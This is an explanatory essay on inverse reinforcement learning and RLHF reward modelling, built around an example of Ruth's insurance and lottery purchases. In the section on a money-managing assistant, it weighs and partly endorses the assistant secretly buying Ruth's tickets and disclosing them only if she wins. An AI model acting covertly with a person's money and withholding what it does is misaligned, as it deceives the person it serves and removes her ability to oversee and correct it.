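Schwarzer and colleagues accept the theorem but add two assumptions: the system has examples with known rewards, and the people it later observes behave like the people in those examples. They prove that, with enough data and a suitable model, the inferred reward approaches the average reward of everyone who behaves in the observed way. If half the people who behave exactly like Ruth get $2 worth of pleasure from a ticket and half get none, the system will infer $1 for all of them.

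To use it on Ruth, someone would first have to find many buyers of insurance and lottery tickets and establish what each one really wanted. In the robot experiments, the researchers knew the rewards because they had written them. The system also needed many examples for the harder task. After watching particularly poor demonstrations, the robot closed 78% of the distance with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled situations in each, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 situations in each.

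Both methods also assume that mistakes carry over from one task to another. In Oprea's riskless boxes, for example, we know what the person is aiming for. But we can use Ruth's errors with the boxes to correct her lottery choices only if she makes the same errors with lotteries, and Oprea's critics dispute that people do.

A learner can also ask for the examples it lacks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) covers people who omit something they care about when showing a robot a task. Its model multiplies how much a person values each feature of the task by a measure of how well the demonstrations reflect that feature, so a low value and a lack of attention can look the same. The robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. Suppose Ruth always buys the cheapest policy and never looks at the deductible. An adviser could show her two policies with the same premium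 and different deductibles. If she clearly prefers the lower deductible, she had probably overlooked it before. This assumes that the comparison reveals a preference she already had and doesn't create one.

### Building in attitudes to risk

Some IRL methods drop the usual assumption that people are risk-neutral. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends an earlier method by Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues. It models a person who considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each action by its expected loss under the worst of them. She is risk-neutral if the range contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains every possible probability.

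Suppose Ruth considers chances between 1% and 2% for her $5,000 loss. She acts as though the worst case, 2%, were true, so going uninsured seems to cost $100 and she buys the $60 policy. If she considers chances between 0.05% and 0.2% for the lottery prize, the worst case is the lowest chance. The ticket is then worth 50 cents to her, so she doesn't buy it for $2. As long as the true odds are in her range, she will never pay more than $1 for the ticket. This learner can therefore explain why she buys insurance without inventing a reward for it, but it can't explain why she would buy the ticket in the same way.

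To infer the range, the method starts with every possible set of probabilities and rules some out with each observed choice. This inference is harder when the learner doesn't know the costs either. A driver who brakes early might think the car in front is likely to stop, or she might really hate collisions. Her behaviour reveals only products of the probabilities and the weights she gives to different costs, just as Ruth's insurance premium revealed only the product of a weight and a loss.

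Singh and colleagues estimate the products of the probabilities and cost weights, then separate the two using the fact that each set must add up to 1. Suppose the products for a sudden stop are 0.05 and 0.15, and those for no stop are 0.20 and 0.60. The probability of a stop is then 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and the weight of the first cost is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. In a simulated example, the estimates came close to the true values, but the method doesn't guarantee this in general.

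In a test of a more elaborate version, ten people in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data from each person, the method predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. This is good evidence that allowing for caution improves predictions. It doesn't show that the method correctly inferred how much the drivers disliked each outcome, because nobody knew their true preferences.

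The model also assumes that doubling all the costs always doubles how bad a risk seems, so caution can't come from a curved utility function. A wide range of probabilities could mean that a driver dislikes risk or that she is unsure of the odds.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) instead models the person with a value function based on prospect theory and estimates its parameters along with her policy. This allows a wider range of attitudes to risk, but Singh and colleagues object that the researcher must choose the form of the utility function and the measure of risk in advance.

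### Where the missing assumptions could come from

To tell preferences from mistakes, a learner needs an assumption about what counts as each. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and behaviour alone can't supply it. They compare their theorem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge one another's aims and errors, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as to machines, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn just by watching one another.

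Even if a person is perfectly rational, a learner needs normative assumptions to infer her well-being from her choices. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that choices can't fully reveal well-being, because the options themselves may affect how she feels. Someone who always gives money when asked might enjoy giving, or might feel guilty if she refused and wish that nobody had asked. Ruth might buy insurance whenever an agent offers it because refusing would make her worry, although she would have been happier without the offer. Letting her choose whether to receive offers may not help, since opting out could worry her just as much.

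A machine could get some of the missing assumptions from people's own judgements of their mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise choices that broke rules they had endorsed. In a shorter online experiment, they also found that mistakes were correlated with response times and measures of cognition. A machine might therefore learn to estimate which choices people would want to revise, even for people it hadn't asked. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after reading an argument, so what people judge to be a mistake may depend on which arguments they see.

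Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he might have a better one. She matches his bet. If she judged her chances by her cards, she expected to win and probably wants the money. If she judged them by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her decision is the same in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we could see how she reached it.

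For Ruth, that would mean using her brain activity to find out whether she computes the ticket's chance of winning, imagines spending the prize, or just repeats last week's purchase. Evidence of either of the first two could count strongly against the habit explanation. But we would first have to know which brain activity represents the chance of winning and which represents imagining the prize.

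## When does it matter which value function is inferred?

An insurer setting next year's premium wants to predict the same kind of choice Ruth has already made. A regulator planning to change the market wants to predict her choices under new conditions. An assistant that manages her money is meant to act on her behalf.

The insurer can use any of the curve, weighting, enjoyment and belief models of Ruth's purchases, because all four predict that she will renew at $61 and drop the policy at $65. The regulator needs to know whether the belief model is right, because a new law that makes lotteries print the odds on every ticket will stop Ruth from buying only if she had the odds wrong. The assistant has the hardest job, because even a perfect forecast of what she will do doesn't show whether she would be better off doing something else.

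### What an assistant should do for Ruth

Suppose a software assistant buys Ruth's tickets and pays her premiums. It could carry on as before, tell her the true odds, stop buying tickets, or buy them secretly and tell her only if she wins. The next table shows how much she gains or loses per ticket, compared with not having one.

| What the assistant does | Curve | Enjoyment | False belief | Weighting, if her weights deserve respect | Weighting, if they are a mistake |
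|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | +$0.10 | +$0.20 | −$1.00 | +$0.10 | −$1.00 |
| Tells her the odds | +$0.10 | +$0.20 | $0 | +$0.10 | −$1.00 |
| Stops buying | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buys secretly | +$0.10 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | +$0.10 | −$1.00 |

In the curve model, the assistant should keep buying tickets, either secretly or openly. In the enjoyment model, it should keep buying them openly. In the belief model, it should correct the person's beliefs about the odds.

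The same reasoning applies to the insurance. The policy is worth $2.50 more than its price in the curve model and $2 more in the enjoyment model, so the assistant should renew it under either model. In the belief model, the policy is worth $10 less than its price, so neither purchase is worth its price once Ruth knows the odds.

If Ruth weights probabilities, the assistant has to decide whether to respect her weights. The case for respecting them is that she knows the odds and nobody has misled her. She will live through one outcome, not the average of all of them, so she may reasonably give a disaster more weight than its probability. An assistant that overrode her weights would replace her attitude to risk with its designers'.

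The case against is that, in this model, Ruth values every dollar equally and her weights lose her money. Over 50 years, she would pay $3,000 in premiums and get back $2,500 on average. What she seems to want also depends on how we group her decisions. If she valued every dollar equally and used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weights, a single ticket would be worth about $14.50 to her. But a thousand tickets in separate draws, considered as one gamble, would be worth only about $1,080, or $1.08 each. An assistant that handles thousands of small decisions has to choose how to group them, and her weights don't determine the grouping.

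The grouping argument is strong against Ruth's weekly lottery habit but weaker against her insuring a rare loss of half her wealth. A sensible assistant would show her that she spends $104 a year on tickets and gets back $52 on average. If she still wanted her ticket, it would be hard to justify refusing her over an average loss of $1 a week.

### Predictions that don't depend on the reward function

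A regulator can sometimes make a reliable forecast without knowing which reward function is right. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out when this is possible in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. Knowing the reward for one action in each state would determine the rewards for all the other actions, so a forecast is reliable if it is the same whatever reward we assume for that one action.

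In the earlier example, Ruth chooses between L, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to A, and R, which gives 0 and leads to B. She picks R 27% of the time. The false rewards of 9 for R and −1 for every period in B fit her choices as well as the true rewards do. The next table shows how often she would pick R after various changes.

| Change | True rewards | False rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to the reward for R | 73% | 73% |
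| Double every reward | 12% | 12% |
| Double only the reward for R | 27% | over 99.9% |
| Make R lead to A | 27% | over 99.9% |

Adding a known amount to a reward is safe. Removing an option is also safe, as long as it doesn't change where the remaining options lead. But changing one reward by a percentage is usually unsafe, because the effect depends on the reward's original size. Changing where actions lead or adding a new option is also unsafe, except in special cases.

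Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied how American landowners choose between crops and other uses of their land. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching between uses were zero. The researchers tested this assumption against land resale prices and rejected it. Their new model still made the same forecast as the earlier one of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. But the two models predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

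Predicting behaviour is not enough to judge welfare. When every reward doubles, both of Ruth's reward functions predict the same choices. But if she is already in B, the true rewards imply that the change does nothing for her, while the false ones imply that it leaves her worse off by 10.

An assistant can still compare some courses of action without knowing Ruth's rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, under the softmax rule, her behaviour determines the difference in long-run reward between any two policies in the same environment. Under both the true and the false rewards, always choosing L beats always choosing R by 1. The result no longer holds if the assistant changes the discount factor. If it thinks Ruth is too impatient and uses 0.99 instead of 0.9, always choosing L is better by 1 under the true rewards and by 91 under the false ones.

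Even in the original environment, whether always choosing L helps Ruth depends on why she picks R. If she picks R by mistake, always choosing L for her would raise her average reward from 0.73 to 1. But if she has good temporary reasons that the assistant can't see, always choosing L would leave her 0.31 worse off.

### How wrong can the choice model be?

All of this assumes that we know, at least roughly, how people turn their wants into choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in that assumption can matter.

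They first show that when actions can vary continuously, a learner can make an enormous error in the inferred reward even if the person behaves almost exactly as it assumes. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the assumed model only at the precise actions in the learner's data. Real people are unlikely to deviate in this way.

Their second answer applies when behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. Under a formal version of this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the choice model. They also collected data from ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed choice model moved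 closer to the players' actual behaviour.

This is good news for anyone trying to improve models of human choice, but it doesn't help us interpret Ruth's two purchases. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best once the choice model is right, but we can't tell from Ruth's purchases which choice model is right.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person can see only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a small nearby reward and misses a large distant one. A learner who assumes she can see all the way ahead concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one. This is consistent with the result about small errors, because mistaking a short-sighted person for a far-sighted one is a large error.

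For some purposes, even a large error is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who assumes the softmax rule will still find the best policy if the person takes the best action most often in every state. The learner can rank all policies correctly only if the person does follow the softmax rule, though the learner can be wrong about how random the person's choices are.

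Suppose Ruth picks the better of two options 73% of the time, however much better it is. The learner will correctly infer which option is better in each case, but it will also infer that all her mistakes are equally bad. If it has time to help her avoid only one, it will have no basis for choosing which. And if a false belief makes her buy the ticket most weeks, she is no longer picking the better option most of the time, and the learner will take her usual mistake for her preference.

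Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard models guarantees that the learner will find the best policy if it has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

We can learn more about a person's values from choices with uncertain outcomes than from easy ones. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests are conclusive, every doctor makes the same decision and we learn nothing about their values. But if a doctor treats anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 10%, she must consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

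The number of decisions we need to observe depends on how many are close calls. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 370 decisions are enough to locate the doctor's threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The method can also work when a doctor ignores some test results, though we need many more decisions if we don't know which results she ignores.

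We could find Ruth's threshold the same way, by offering her the $60 policy at many different chances of losing $5,000. In the curve model, she buys when the chance is above 60 ÷ 6,250, or 0.96%. In the enjoyment model, the comfort of being insured is worth $12 to her, so she buys when the chance is above 48 ÷ 5,000, which is also 0.96%. If her weights or beliefs are 1.25 times the true chance throughout this range, the other two models give 0.96% as well.

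Laidlaw and Russell assume that people maximise expected utility and know the probabilities, and they leave prospect theory to later work. Under those assumptions, a learner would infer that losing $5,000 counts as $6,250 to Ruth. It would predict her insurance purchases perfectly but renew her policy even if she had misjudged the odds.

### Training on human comparisons

Many AI developers face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, applies the softmax rule to each pair:

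probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β* × [*r*(A) − *r*(B)])),

where *r* is the score and *β* measures how reliably people choose the higher-scoring answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is a standard choice model in economics, the binary logit.

Suppose people compare two answers to a question about whether to buy a lottery ticket like Ruth's. Answer A recommends the ticket as fun, and answer B warns that it pays back only half its price. If 73% prefer A and *β* is 1, A scores 1 point more than B. This difference would be the same whether those people enjoyed lotteries, gave small chances extra weight or had the odds wrong. The formula treats any departure from the scores as random noise and has no separate term for a bias that pushes most people the same way.

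It doesn't account for disagreement between people either. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Answer B is the natural compromise in the first case and A in the second, but we can't tell from comparisons of pairs which case we have. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a general result of this kind, and says that researchers need people to rank three or more answers to identify the different types of people.

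Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so a reward that gives each answer a single score has to misrepresent some of them. One pair of answers is preferred to the other pair on average in direct comparisons, but the fitted reward gives it a lower average score.

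Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct for bias by letting *β* vary. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and the more likely this is, the lower the choice's *β*. Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If every choice has the same *β*, the biased answer gets the higher score whatever *β* is, because changing *β* only rescales the scores. If the biased choices each get a *β* of 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9, the correct choice outweighs the other three.

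They tested this on questions covering 29 biases, using artificial training data in which three out of four choices were biased. The model answered correctly 42% of the time before this training, less than 2% after training with a fixed *β*, and 68% after training with a *β* that varied. The improvement depended on how well the judge could recognise each bias. For biases where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the method helped by at most one percentage point.

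The results show that the method can work when somebody has already settled which answers are mistakes. The language model can apply that normative assumption, but it can't justify it. Deciding in advance is reasonable for errors such as thinking that heads is due after a run of tails, but less reasonable for attitudes to risk. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. But they also list people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains among the biases that can distort feedback, and someone might knowingly endorse that attitude.

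### Acting without knowing which model is right

The simplest approach is to pick one model and act on it. Hong and colleagues note that researchers often estimate a single best reward because methods that assign a probability to every possible reward are harder to use on large problems. One model is enough to predict Ruth's next renewal. But an assistant that settled on the curve model might start secretly buying tickets for her. If Ruth buys tickets for fun, each secret purchase would lose her $1.

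The assistant could instead keep several models and average over them. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the ticket is worth 10 cents more to Ruth than it costs, and a 20% chance that buying it is a mistake that costs her $1. On average, buying the ticket loses her 12 cents, so the assistant should stop buying it, even though it thinks she is probably right. If the ticket might instead be worth $3 to her, buying it gains her 60 cents on average. We know from her purchase only that she values the ticket at $2 or more, so the assistant's decision depends largely on a guess about how much more.

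Economists sometimes avoid such guesses by reporting the full range of results. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, calculate bounds on behaviour and welfare that cover every model compatible with the data. For Ruth, stopping the tickets could do anything from costing her 20 cents to saving her $1 each time, so the bounds don't settle whether to stop. Telling her the odds gains her between nothing and $1, so it is never worse than carrying on. (It might be worse if thinking about the odds spoiled her daydreams.)

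The assistant can also ask Ruth about her preferences, but it only needs to learn what would change its decision. If she still wants the ticket after seeing the odds and the yearly total, it rarely matters whether the reason is her utility curve or weights she stands by. It is worth asking whether she wants to know about the ticket before the draw, because her answer would affect what the assistant does.

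Ruth's answers may not be reliable. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people can find it hard to judge options described in the abstract. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces, and researchers then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for a rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. If the assistant had started buying Ruth's tickets by mistake, she might give equally confident reasons for wanting them.

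The assistant would learn more from a trial than from another question. With her agreement, it could stop buying tickets for two months and then ask whether she wanted to start again. If she had missed looking forward to Saturday, $1 a week would be a reasonable price for it. If she hadn't noticed the tickets were gone, the assistant would have good reason to suggest not buying them again.
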